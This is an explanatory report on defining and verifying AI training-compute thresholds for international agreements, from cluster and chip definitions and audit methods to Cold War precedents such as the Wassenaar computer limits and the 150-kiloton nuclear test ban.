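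The Commerce Department's proposed regulation of September 2024 kept the 10^20 figure but specified that it meant speed without sparsity. It also raised the network test to 300 Gbit/s and dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre. It still didn't name a bit length, so the number of GB300 chips needed to reach 10^20 ranges from about 6,700 in FP4 to 40,000 in FP16.

Proposals for international agreements set lower limits. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight in *How to Catch a GPU* and found cluster limits in three. Andrea Miotti and colleagues would require licences for clusters above 10^17 FLOP/s and ban those above 10^19. The physicist Anthony Aguirre's limits are ten times higher. Scher and colleagues would allow clusters of more than 16 H100e only in facilities that international inspectors monitor.

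| Definition | Limit | H100s needed in FP16 | H100s needed in FP8 | What joins the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^20 operations per second | 101,000 | 50,500 | One data centre; links above 100 Gbit/s |
| Commerce Department proposal | 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity | 101,000 | 50,500 | Links above 300 Gbit/s |
| Miotti and colleagues, licence | 10^17 FLOP/s | 101 | 51 | |
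| Aguirre, licence | 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,011 | 505 | |
| November 2026 export rule | 12,000,000 TPP for the covered companies | 758 | 758 | One data centre, or linked data centres |
| Scher and colleagues | More than 16 H100e, or more than 1,280 GB of memory | 17 | 17 | One location, links above 25 Gbit/s, or joint workloads |

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100e, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, because individuals rarely own that many. At full speed, 16 H100s would need two years in FP16, or one year in FP8, to perform 10^24 operations, the most the draft allows for a training run.

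Their definition also counts memory, to make it harder to hide a large run by dividing it among many small groups of chips. A group with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for 16 H100s, qualifies whatever its speed. This makes a big difference for chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed. It would take 20 Ascend 910Cs to exceed the speed limit but only 11 to exceed the memory limit. For the H20, the numbers are 107 and 14.

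The units in the draft are also easy to confuse. One H100 has a TPP of 15,824, and 16 H100s have a combined FP16 speed of 15,824 TFLOP/s. The numbers match only by coincidence, because the limit is 16 chips and FP16 uses 16 bits.

### Training across several sites

A definition that requires chips to be in one building does not cover training runs spread across several. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across multiple data centres, and OpenAI has said the same of GPT-4.5. Two sites with 80,000 H100s apiece would each have been below the executive order's limit, at 7.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s in FP16, but together they would have exceeded it, at almost 1.6 × 10^20.

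The Commerce Department dropped the one-site requirement, which makes the speed of the connection between sites the deciding factor. In ordinary training, all the chips exchange corrections after every step. For a model with 405 billion parameters in FP16, one full set of corrections is 810 gigabytes, which takes 26 seconds to send over a 250 Gbit/s link. If each step otherwise takes five seconds, the run slows down about sixfold, so two sites with such a link would be a poor substitute for one large cluster.

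Developers can reduce this delay by having the sites communicate less often. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each group of machines trains its own copy of the model for up to several hundred steps before the groups combine their changes. If they combine them every 500 steps, the same 26 seconds add only about 1% to the run's length. The two sites would then work as one cluster even though their link is below the Commerce Department's 300 Gbit/s.

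The openly documented low-bandwidth training runs have been small so far. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used machines on three continents to train a model with 10 billion parameters, about a fortieth as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Combining the copies of the model less often can also reduce how much it learns from each operation. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect low-bandwidth training to make any fixed limit harder to maintain, because developers could do the same amount of computing with consumer graphics cards or with hardware spread across many places.

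The 25 Gbit/s test in Scher and colleagues' draft would cover the link between the two sites. They picked that speed because connections outside data centres are normally slower. The draft also covers chips with slower links if they are networked to perform workloads together, but that rule is harder to check. An inspector can measure a link's speed from the equipment, but needs some knowledge of what the chips are computing to tell whether two groups share a workload.

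*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers any use of thousands of AI chips over several months and does not define a cluster by its location. It treats "large, decentralized collections of AI chips" as something to look for alongside hidden data centres. This approach fits distributed training better than a one-site rule does. It would still need specific numbers before anyone could enforce it, because the meaning of "thousands" and "several months" could be disputed for almost any mid-sized company.

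### Ways to define frontier hardware

An agreement also has to say which chips it covers. The simplest approach is a minimum score, as in American export controls, but every score favours some designs. The H20 has a low TPP, but its memory makes it useful for inference. A score based on memory bandwidth would rank Jalapeño, which can't train a model, far above the H100, at about 4.6 H100e. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that trackers usually measure the bandwidth of separate high-bandwidth memory. This measure misses chips from Groq and Cerebras, which have fast memory built into the processor. Even operations per second may not be comparable, because on some unusual designs one operation does more useful work per unit of data.

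Another option is to define frontier hardware by manufacturing process. Scher and colleagues call a chip advanced if it was made on a 28-nanometre process or a newer one. According to ChinaTalk, the chips in cars and washing machines typically come from processes of 28 nanometres or larger, so a line at 28 includes almost every serious AI chip. It also includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Scher and colleagues rely on the 16 H100e limit to exclude these devices, rather than drawing a sharp line between AI chips and other advanced chips.

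An inspector can check which process made a chip by examining its transistors, without trusting the seller's data sheet. The US and China have already used similar process thresholds, with the US using about 16 nanometres for performance density and China using 14 nanometres in its suspended rare-earth rule. The names need care, because "28 nanometres" and "14 nanometres" are now labels for generations of technology and don't match the size of any particular part of a transistor.

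A list of named products would leave the least room for argument about the chips on it. The draft agreement's definition of a cluster names examples such as NVIDIA's 72-chip GB200 system and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, and the American rule of January 2026 names the H200 and MI325X as chips that qualify for review. But lists go out of date quickly. OpenAI and Broadcom took nine months to turn Jalapeño's detailed design into a version ready for manufacture, and NVIDIA turned the H100 into the H800 by slowing one part of it. A list would need a rule for modified versions and a body that could add products without renegotiating the agreement.

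The parties could also define frontier hardware relative to the best chip on sale, for example as any chip with at least half its TPP. The line would have been about 7,900 when the H100 was the best chip. It would have risen to 18,000 with the B200, which would have excluded the H100, and would be 30,000 with the GB300. This approach suits a government that wants to preserve its lead over a rival, but it is a poor fit for a safety agreement because an H100 can still train the same models after NVIDIA releases something faster. The parties would also have to decide whether chips like Jalapeño, which OpenAI plans to use in its own data centres, count as "on sale".

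A relative limit can also apply to a country's whole stock of chips. In December 2025 John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House select committee on China, proposed a "rolling technical threshold" that would cap China's total AI compute at 10% of America's. He also considered memory and network bandwidth, according to ChinaTalk, and aimed to stop China from accumulating large numbers of chips that each fell below the export limits.

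To enforce such a cap, the United States would need a good estimate of China's stock. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two independent estimates, one that counted chips by source and one that inferred the total from the needs of Chinese AI models. Both came to about 2.8 million H100e. ChinaTalk was confident only that the figure was right to within an order of magnitude, mainly because of smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If the estimate could be off by a factor of three in either direction, a true share of 10% could look like anything from 3% to 30%. The choice of 8-bit speed, TPP or memory as the basis for the H100e would add further disagreement.

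## How could a rival check a declared compute figure?

At present, a rival could do little more than check whether a developer's numbers agree with one another. Developers estimate their own training compute, and no treaty gives one state access to the logs of another state's companies. The EU comes closest because it can demand documents from any company, including foreign ones, that offers a model in Europe. Researchers have proposed stronger methods, including counters built into chips and audits of everything a company runs on its chips. Each method works for some definitions of compute but not others, so negotiators would have to choose the definition and the method together.

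### What developers report now

The European Commission lets providers estimate training compute by any method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. They must document the method, their assumptions and the uncertainties. The Commission allows this margin because precise figures are hard to obtain, especially before training ends.

Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary route to showing compliance with the AI Act, can use its *Model Documentation Form* to report their training compute, to at least two significant figures, and how they measured it. They also enter the number of parameters, amount of training data, electricity used, and length of training in days and chip-days (for example, 400,000 A100-days). Signatories must keep old versions of the form for ten years after the model goes on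 the market, so an auditor could consult them long after a run.

Two significant figures can be too few near a threshold. A run of 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP rounds to 1.0 × 10^25, which doesn't appear to exceed the European threshold.

The company keeps the form to itself until the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, requests specific items. Each request must state its purpose and cover only what the office strictly needs. National regulators in the member states can get information through the AI Office, but in less detail. For training compute they get only the order of magnitude, and "about 10^25" could mean anything from roughly 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25. If member governments learn no more than this, a rival power would probably struggle to get the two-digit figure.

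### Comparing two estimates

Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators require two estimates of every total, one from the hardware and one from the architecture. A gap of more than tenfold would be evidence of non-compliance. Smaller gaps are normal. Across 23 models in Epoch AI's data, the two estimates differed by an average factor of 1.4, with a spread of 0.68 either way, so a twofold gap would not be unusual. The comparison covered only models whose developers had disclosed the necessary details, so it provides little evidence about developers with something to hide.

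The two estimates are also less independent than they look. Developers often calculate utilisation from the model, multiplying the tokens the cluster processes each second by the operations the architecture needs per token, then dividing by the cluster's peak speed. If they put that utilisation into the hardware formula, the number of chips and their peak speed cancel out, leaving the architecture estimate again. The two figures then always match, so their agreement doesn't confirm either one. For a real test, the utilisation has to come from another source, such as the chips' activity records.

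An auditor also needs a rule for combining two different estimates into one total. Erben and colleagues suggest the harmonic mean, which falls closer to the lower estimate than the ordinary average does. With estimates of 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25, the ordinary average is 1.02 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10^24, so the choice of average decides whether the model crosses the European threshold of 10^25. A regulator can accept that, but rivals might prefer to use the higher estimate, because a party that wanted to understate its total would gain more from lowering one estimate under the harmonic mean than under the ordinary average.

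### The records an auditor would need

Erben and colleagues want developers to document each phase of training separately, with a formula and links to the records that supply its inputs. They would also require diagrams of how data moves between phases, since these show whether a computation belongs in the total. The table lists the main inputs and whether anyone besides the developer might have a copy.

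| Record | Estimate it supports | In the EU form | Who else might have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Hardware | As chip-days | Chip seller, cloud company |
| Length of the run | Hardware | Yes | Cloud company |
| Number format | Hardware | Only if the developer describes it | Usually nobody |
| Utilisation | Hardware | Only if the developer describes it | Cloud company, in part |
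| Active parameters | Architecture | Total parameters only | Anyone, if the developer publishes the model |
| Tokens processed, including repeats | Architecture | Size of the dataset | Usually nobody |
| Electricity | Check on chip-hours | Yes | Electricity supplier |

A model can process far more tokens in training than its dataset contains. One of the Commission's example models went through 61 billion tokens of text 164 times, or about 10 trillion in total. An auditor who used only the dataset's size would get a compute figure 164 times too low.

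Electricity use is an appealing check because the supplier meters it. Running at their rated power of 700 watts each, 3,300 H100s use about 5,500 megawatt-hours in 100 days, not counting cooling and other equipment. An auditor could work backwards from the bill to the chip-hours. But a chip also draws power while it waits for data, and the bill doesn't show whether the chips used 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. The EU's form also allows a company that doesn't know its energy consumption to estimate it from the computing resources it used. An electricity figure estimated that way can't confirm the compute figure it was derived from.

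Cloud companies can offer better evidence, because their billing records already show which chips each customer used and for how long. Erben and colleagues consider it technically feasible to estimate training compute from these records. The estimate is only an upper limit for a customer's largest run, because the customer may have used the chips for several things. This method is also of little use when the developer owns the data centre. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so European regulators would need other governments' help to get the data.

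Regulators could also infer compute from a model's test scores and investigate models that score unusually well for their declared totals. This would suit a rival because it requires no access to the developer. However, it would also flag developers who had found a more efficient method or distilled a larger model, neither of which is cheating under the European count.

None of these comparisons reliably detects fraud, because a developer that prepares all its figures together can make them consistent. Erben and colleagues concede that only direct access to the hardware, by the regulator or a trusted third party, would remove this dependence on the developer's word.

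### Work that chips do twice

Even an auditor with direct access to the chips might find more operations than an honest developer declared, because of a technique called recomputation. During the forward pass, each layer of a model produces intermediate results called activations, which the chip needs again in the backward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often have the chip discard some and calculate them again later.

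Repeating the whole forward pass once raises the work of training by a third, from about six operations per parameter per token to eight. A run declared at 10^25 FLOP would then use about 1.33 × 10^25 on the hardware. Chips could also calculate some results more than twice to save still more memory. If they repeated the forward pass one and a half times on average, the hardware total would reach 1.5 × 10^25.

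The European Commission's guidelines let providers leave recomputation out of their compute totals. This makes sense if the total is meant to indicate a model's capabilities, since repeating a calculation doesn't make the model more capable. Leaving it out also keeps the total from depending on how much memory a developer's chips have. Huawei's Ascend 910C has more memory than the H100, so a Chinese developer may need less recomputation than an American one training the same model.

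Leaving recomputation out of the declared figure makes the figure harder to check. If a developer declares 10^25 operations and an inspector measures 1.33 × 10^25 in the data centre, the inspector has to decide whether the extra third was recomputation or undeclared training. Chip totals alone can't settle this, so the inspector would have to see how the developer configured the training software. An agreement that counted every operation would avoid the question, although the parties would have to set the limit higher to allow the same models.

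### What a margin of error does to a ceiling

The Commission's 30% margin applies to the reported figure, so a provider that declares 10^25 FLOP could have used as much as 1.3 × 10^25. From the declaration alone, a rival can be certain that a run stayed at or below 10^25 only if the declared figure is no higher than 10^25 ÷ 1.3, or about 7.7 × 10^24, and that it went over only if the declared figure is above 10^25 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4 × 10^25. If the declared figure falls between these two values, the rival can't tell from it whether the model crossed the threshold.

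The highest safe declaration also depends on how the margin is worded. If the agreement instead required the reported figure to be within 30% of the true one, that limit would fall to 7.0 × 10^24, because a developer could have reported only 70% of what it used.

The table shows how other margins would affect a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP.

| How far the true total may exceed the declared one | Source of the margin | Highest declaration that guarantees compliance | Largest true total behind a declaration of 10^25 |
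|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Dean and Larsen's claim for audited logs | 9.4 × 10^24 | 1.06 × 10^25 |
| 30% | European Commission | 7.7 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 40% | Average gap between the two estimates | 7.1 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| Twofold | A gap that is not unusual | 5 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Tenfold | Erben and colleagues' evidence of non-compliance | 10^24 | 10^26 |

The margin has to count against either developers or inspectors. With a ceiling of 10^25 and a 30% margin, developers would have to aim below the ceiling and lose 23% of the compute that the agreement allows them. If the margin counts against inspectors instead, they can't object until a measurement exceeds 1.3 × 10^25. Developers who know this can plan runs of that size, so the ceiling could in practice be 30% higher.

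A 30% error may not matter much strategically. According to Erben and colleagues, the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so 30% was worth only about two months of growth. The error matters more politically, because a government could mistake it for cheating by a rival. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same difficulty when they measured each other's nuclear tests. Recomputation alone could cause such a dispute, because one full repeat of the forward pass adds 33%. That is just outside the Commission's 30% margin, so an honest developer could appear to have broken the rule.

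A limit on a country's total training compute would be less sensitive to errors in individual estimates. If 25 runs of equal size each had an independent error of about 30%, the error in their sum would be only about 6%, because overestimates and underestimates would partly cancel. But errors with a common cause, such as an assumed utilisation that is too low for every run, wouldn't cancel.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

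Inspectors could account for all the chip time in a data centre instead of verifying the total for one model. A site with 100,000 H100s has 240 million chip-hours in 100 days. The operator would have to assign every hour to a training run, customer service, research, idle time or some other use, and inspectors would check that the hours add up. They wouldn't need to know the architecture of any model, so companies would reveal little about their designs.

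Chip-hours are easier to check than operations because no one has to estimate utilisation, and they can still put an upper limit on hidden training. In FP16 at 35% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 8 million H100-hours, or 3.3% of the hours available at this site. A run of 10^26 takes about 80 million, or a third. If the accounts were accurate to within 6%, about 14 million hours could be missing, which is enough to hide a run of 10^25. A run of 10^26 would not fit, even if the developer switched to FP8 and reached 60% utilisation.

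The method therefore works better when the ceiling is high and the site is small. With the same 6% error, ten such sites under one owner could have ten times as many hours missing. Inspectors would need smaller margins of error for the largest companies, which are also the most likely to train frontier models.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests first auditing the jobs that use the most compute to check whether they are for capabilities research. This would save effort, but it would miss a large run that a developer had split into small jobs. Seferis and Fist's *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* concludes that cloud companies could probably detect such splitting, but this relies on assumptions about what those companies can observe.

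Chip-hour accounting suits an agreement that limits total computing capacity or the share of it used for training. It also suits a definition of training compute that counts everything the chips do. It fits the EU's count poorly, because evaluations, failed experiments and recomputation take up chip time but don't count towards a model's total. Cloud companies already do much of the necessary record-keeping, so the method could start soon at sites that both sides know about. It can't reveal what happens at undeclared sites, so governments would also need to track chip sales and look for large clusters by other means. Few companies own clusters big enough for frontier training, which makes the search easier.

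### Auditing workload logs

If the parties care what the chips were doing, they need to account for more than hours. Dean and Larsen propose that AI companies log every job they run, with its chip-hours, chip type, time and user. For a research job, the log would also include the code and datasets and point to any other jobs that job started. For inference, it would record the model, the number of tokens and whether the output goes into training.

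The company would then sort the jobs into capabilities work and other work, partly by hand and partly with AI. It might publish the results every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. In one example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers, while 7% is idle. The rest goes to safeguards, other research and answering customers whose conversations the company later trains on.

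Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version of this scheme is robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, because companies would have strong reasons to get around it. They claim that further measures could hold the error to about 6% even under significant pressure to evade the scheme. That is a fifth of the Commission's margin, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the 6% applies to how a company divides its compute and the Commission's margin applies to the total for a single model. The 6% is also a design estimate for a system that companies haven't built yet. When Dean and Larsen published the proposal in November 2026, they wrote that they were not very confident in any given detail of it.

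In principle, officials applying different counting rules could use the same logs of this kind. In the earlier example, a developer used 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, 2.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 3 × 10^25 for generating private training texts. At 35% utilisation throughout, the log would record about 43 million H100-hours of pre-training, 20 million of reinforcement learning and 24 million of text generation. A California official would convert the first two figures into FLOP, and a European official would convert all three.

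The proposed log isn't quite enough for this, because the entries for research jobs don't name the model. An auditor would have to work out which jobs contributed to which model from the code, the datasets and the links between jobs. Dean and Larsen don't need this information, since they want to limit the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities work, not the total for any one model. A treaty that set a limit per model would need each entry to include the model's name, the number format and the utilisation.

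Their approach also has trouble separating capabilities work from safety work. They count a job as capabilities work if it makes models more capable in any way, even if it also makes them safer, and they admit that they can't define the category crisply. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), which proposes seven principles for counting standards, warns against rules that discourage responsible risk management. Under a tight cap on capabilities work, a company would have a reason to cut safety research that also makes its models more capable. But a narrower definition would let the company relabel capabilities research as safety work.

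Companies also promise some customers not to keep their conversations, so for those customers the log would record how many tokens the model processed but not the text. An auditor could check the amount of compute but would have less evidence of what it was used for.

Lifland (2026), who works with Dean and Larsen at the AI Futures Project, makes a broader case for such audits in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, arguing that nearly every restriction on the inputs to AI research depends on them, including rules that don't mention compute. Without them, a company could comply on the chips that inspectors can see and do the prohibited work on others. This is a persuasive reason to cover all of a company's chips, but it doesn't show that the audits would be accurate enough.

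Rival states would find choosing an auditor as difficult as the logging. Dean and Larsen would first have companies include the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California requires, and later in financial statements or a similar channel with real legal liability. That gives American executives a reason to be truthful with American authorities, but it would not reassure Beijing, which would want its own inspectors or an international team to see the logs. Washington would ask for the same in China. Companies could begin logging before states agree on inspectors, so that the records would be there to audit if they did.

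### Counters built into the hardware

The most direct evidence would come from the chips. Each chip could record its activity in a form that its owner can't alter, and inspectors could read the records at intervals. The AI researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a system of this type in 2023 that would also track chips through the supply chain. Erben and colleagues think a complete version could be highly effective at finding both underreported and undeclared training runs. They note that the technology isn't available yet and that it would need cooperation from governments, chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers around the world.

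A counter would be best at checking a definition based on physical activity, such as the total operations a group of chips performed. It could remove the uncertainty about utilisation, which otherwise gives outside estimates a threefold range. If it also recorded the number format, inspectors could calculate an FP16-equivalent total, as the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues requires.

A simple counter would be much worse at checking the European definition, because it can't distinguish a failed experiment from a successful one, or generating private training texts from answering a customer. It would include recomputation and could count operations that the Commission leaves out. To apply the Commission's rules, an auditor would have to match the counter's records with workload logs. The counter would still be useful, because the developer could no longer change the total, only the explanation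 of how it used the chips.

Counters would also take a long time to become widespread, because millions of AI chips already in use lack them and a government could keep using those chips for years. Chinese officials would have little reason to trust a counter that NVIDIA designed under American export rules, and American officials would be equally wary of one from Huawei. Each side would need to examine the other's design and test samples of the finished chips, which would reveal more about the hardware than a log of chip-hours does.

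## Have rival states agreed on technical limits of this kind before?

Governments that distrust one another have agreed on technical limits before, and three cases are similar enough to compute thresholds to be useful. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Two groups of exporting states, both of which now include Russia, set limits on the computers and missiles they would sell freely. China belongs to neither group, and only the nuclear limit restricted what the parties themselves could do.

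### Computer speed and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of governments (40 in 2006) that coordinate their export controls on conventional arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Members agree on a common list of goods and thresholds, apply it through their own licensing laws, and exchange information about some exports to non-members. Decisions need consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block a change.

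Until 2006 the members rated computers by Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Like the TPP score for AI chips, CTP was a theoretical peak that an exporter calculated from a machine's specifications. The United States applied its national-security controls to computers above 260 MTOPS until 1998, when it raised the limit to 2,000. By early 2006 the limit was 190,000, about 730 times what it had been eight years earlier.

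The limit had to rise because ordinary computers kept getting faster, and a fixed number would soon have covered machines that buyers could get anywhere. The American regulations also exempted computers of up to 500 MTOPS from a duty to notify Congress about certain sales. The agency in charge raised the main limit several times but overlooked this exemption, which ended up covering only computers that no longer needed a national-security licence.

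Raising the threshold couldn't fix the flaws in the CTP formula. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) lists them. CTP counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors could by then do very quickly for sound and video, so it overstated their usefulness for scientific work by as much as a factor of two. It also failed to separate clusters of ordinary processors from vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once and mattered more for military research.

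In December 2005 the members agreed to replace CTP with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP):

APP = (F₁ × S₁ × W₁) + (F₂ × S₂ × W₂) + …

For each processor, F is the number of 64-bit floating-point operations per clock cycle, S is the clock speed, and W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The result is in weighted teraFLOPS (WT). The new limit was 0.75 WT, so a vector machine reached it at about 0.83 trillion operations per second and any other machine at 2.5 trillion. The Bureau called the 0.3 weight a rough approximation of how the two kinds of machine compared across a representative range of applications.

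Since 1999 people had suggested other replacements, from counting processors to including the speed of memory and of the links between processors. American officials rejected these because they were hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers. The United States later added memory bandwidth to its chip rules, but it didn't need 39 other governments to agree to those rules.

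The 0.75 limit came partly from tests of the computers that the American defence and energy departments used, and partly from what China, which was outside the arrangement, could already do. Chinese organisations had built clusters of off-the-shelf machines that appeared on the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest computers, so a lower limit would have restricted sales of a capability that China already had.

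To convert the lower limits elsewhere in its regulations, the Bureau found a chip that matched each old limit, calculated the chip's APP and rounded up. For the 6 MTOPS limit it used the Intel 386, a processor from the 1980s, which gave 0.00001 WT. Every computer at or below 190,000 MTOPS was also below 0.75 WT, so the change of formula did not restrict any additional computers. Negotiators could move from one definition of training compute to another in the same way, by recalculating known models under the new definition.

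Exporters calculated their own scores, and each government decided on its own licences. No member inspected another's computers, and no tribunal settled disagreements. Members didn't have to use the same limit for every purpose, so states can share a unit while disagreeing about the threshold. For foreign-made computers containing certain American chips, the United States used 0.75 WT for one group of destinations and 0.002 WT for Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria.

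The update took more than a year. The United States did its review in 2004 and put a proposal to the other members in April 2005. The members agreed that December, and the American rule followed in April 2006. The members have raised the APP limit repeatedly since then, and it stood at 29 WT in the American rules by the end of 2018.

APP also suits only some purposes. In 2006 officials stopped counting calculations on short numbers because they inflated the scores of machines that weren't much use for scientific simulation. TPP gives those calculations full credit because AI developers get most of their speed from them. Each choice makes sense for the danger its makers had in mind, but an AI treaty that adopted APP because 40 states had already accepted it would leave out most of the speed that AI developers use.

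### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. According to *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), a memoir by a participant in the later Moscow talks, the nuclear powers went on testing intensively. On 3 July 1974, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground weapons tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. That is the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

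Seismology had little to do with the 150-kiloton limit that the United States and the Soviet Union set on underground nuclear tests in the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the American arms control agency suggested 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviet side could answer, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger learned that the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Foreign seismic stations could have monitored any of these limits. The highest interfered least with the American weapons programme, and because the treaty didn't take effect until 1976, both sides had almost two years to test larger designs first.

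Both governments also saw that a state could label a weapons test as civilian, so a companion treaty, signed in 1976, applied the same 150-kiloton limit to nuclear explosions for civilian purposes such as excavation.

#### The same magnitude, two different yields

Each side planned to measure the other's tests from abroad with seismometers. A large explosion sends out P waves, which compress the rock they pass through, much as sound compresses air. Seismologists calculate a magnitude from the size of these waves at many stations, then convert it into a yield with a formula based on explosions of known yield. The Americans had based their formula mainly on tests in Nevada.

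The rock under Nevada is unusually hot at depth and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The rock under Semipalatinsk, the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, absorbs far less. An explosion there looked larger from a distance than an equal explosion in Nevada, so analysts had to subtract a correction, the "magnitude bias", before they used the Nevada formula. In Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, the formula for large tests, with the correction written in, amounts to:

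log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × (magnitude − bias) − 4.95

Magnitudes are logarithmic, so a small change in the correction has a large effect. The largest Soviet tests after 1976 reached a magnitude of about 6.2, which gives these estimates:

| Correction for the site | Source of the correction | Estimated yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nevada formula, unadjusted | 630 |
| 0.2 | US government, from 1977 | 350 |
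| 0.35 | Analysis of the signal's frequencies | 230 |
| 0.45 | Evernden and Marsh | 170 |

If 0.45 was right, a legal test of exactly 150 kilotons would have had a magnitude of about 6.15, and the government's correction would have produced an estimate of about 307 kilotons, roughly twice the limit.

American officials had reason to know that the Nevada formula could overstate yields elsewhere. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska, and the formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface, provided a way to check the correction because they depend much less on the deep rock. When Evernden and Marsh compared 33 Soviet tests, the uncorrected P-wave yields were three to four times the Rayleigh-wave yields, and a correction of 0.45 brought the two into line for Semipalatinsk.

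Even after the correction, the five largest tests averaged about 175 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh thought the tests might have been slightly over the limit, the correction might have been too small, or local rock or small errors in the formula might have shifted the result.

#### Accusations of cheating

The US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons as soon as the treaty took effect in 1976, and the Carter administration protested in private. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel accepted that the estimates needed correcting, but it recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, to be relatively sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. This reduced the risk of missing a violation but made a false accusation more likely.

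From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The charge had support outside government, for example in the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984).

Part of the quarrel was about what an error margin meant. American methods had a "factor of 2" uncertainty, so 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defence officials told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1-in-40 chance of measuring 150 or less, and an equal chance of measuring above 600. A government that planned to cheat couldn't control the direction of the error. The same reasoning would apply to random errors in a compute estimate, but not to errors that a developer introduced on purpose.

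Combining independent methods would have narrowed the margin. If each method is uncertain by a factor K and there are Z of them, the combined factor is

F = e^(ln K ÷ √Z)

For K = 2, the formula gives 1.6 with two methods and 1.5 with three. It assumes independent errors, but a developer's hardware and architecture estimates of training compute often share an input, so a rival couldn't count on the same gain.

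Van der Vink and Paine argue that many officials who criticised seismic methods mainly wanted to avoid a complete test ban. Both writers favoured a complete ban, but a former Pentagon official made a similar point after he left office in 1988, saying that some people in government welcomed the time spent on monitoring techniques that would be useless under such a ban.

The treaty's design also prolonged the dispute. Under the original protocol, each side would disclose the yields of two past tests for each geologically distinct area, which would have shown how large the correction should be. But the exchange was due only on ratification, and some senators opposed ratification because they didn't trust the yield estimates. President Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate to seek a complete ban instead. The two sides exchanged the data in June 1988, more than 12 years after they began to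 observe the limit.

#### Measuring each other's explosions

President Reagan wanted yields measured at the test site, and his administration favoured a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the yield. Officials claimed the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. That depended on careful placement, since a one-metre error in the distance could change the estimate by about 50 kilotons. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that well-calibrated seismic methods would be about as accurate.

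In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union held the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear test on its territory. For the Nevada test, the American cable method gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit of 150. Soviet scientists used seismometers, a method Washington had called inadequate, and measured 140 kilotons, the yield the Americans had planned. The State Department said the test had complied with the limit, and the Soviet news agency TASS played up the story.

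The episode also showed why the treaty needed some tolerance. The parties had agreed in advance that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year wouldn't count as violations. Without that clause, the reading from the Americans' preferred instrument would have put the United States in violation.

Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed a new protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, on 1 June 1990. Each side had to disclose the boundaries and geology of its test sites. The other side could send inspectors to tests above 35 kilotons, and above 50 it could measure the shock wave with cables and use seismic stations inside the country. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1990) explains why these thresholds were so far below the limit. To hide an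 illegal test in a large underground cavity, the Soviet Union would now have to make it look like 35 kilotons instead of 150. The committee estimated that a cavity big enough to disguise 300 kilotons would take years to build and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. At the same ratio of 35 to 150, inspections under a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would start at about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

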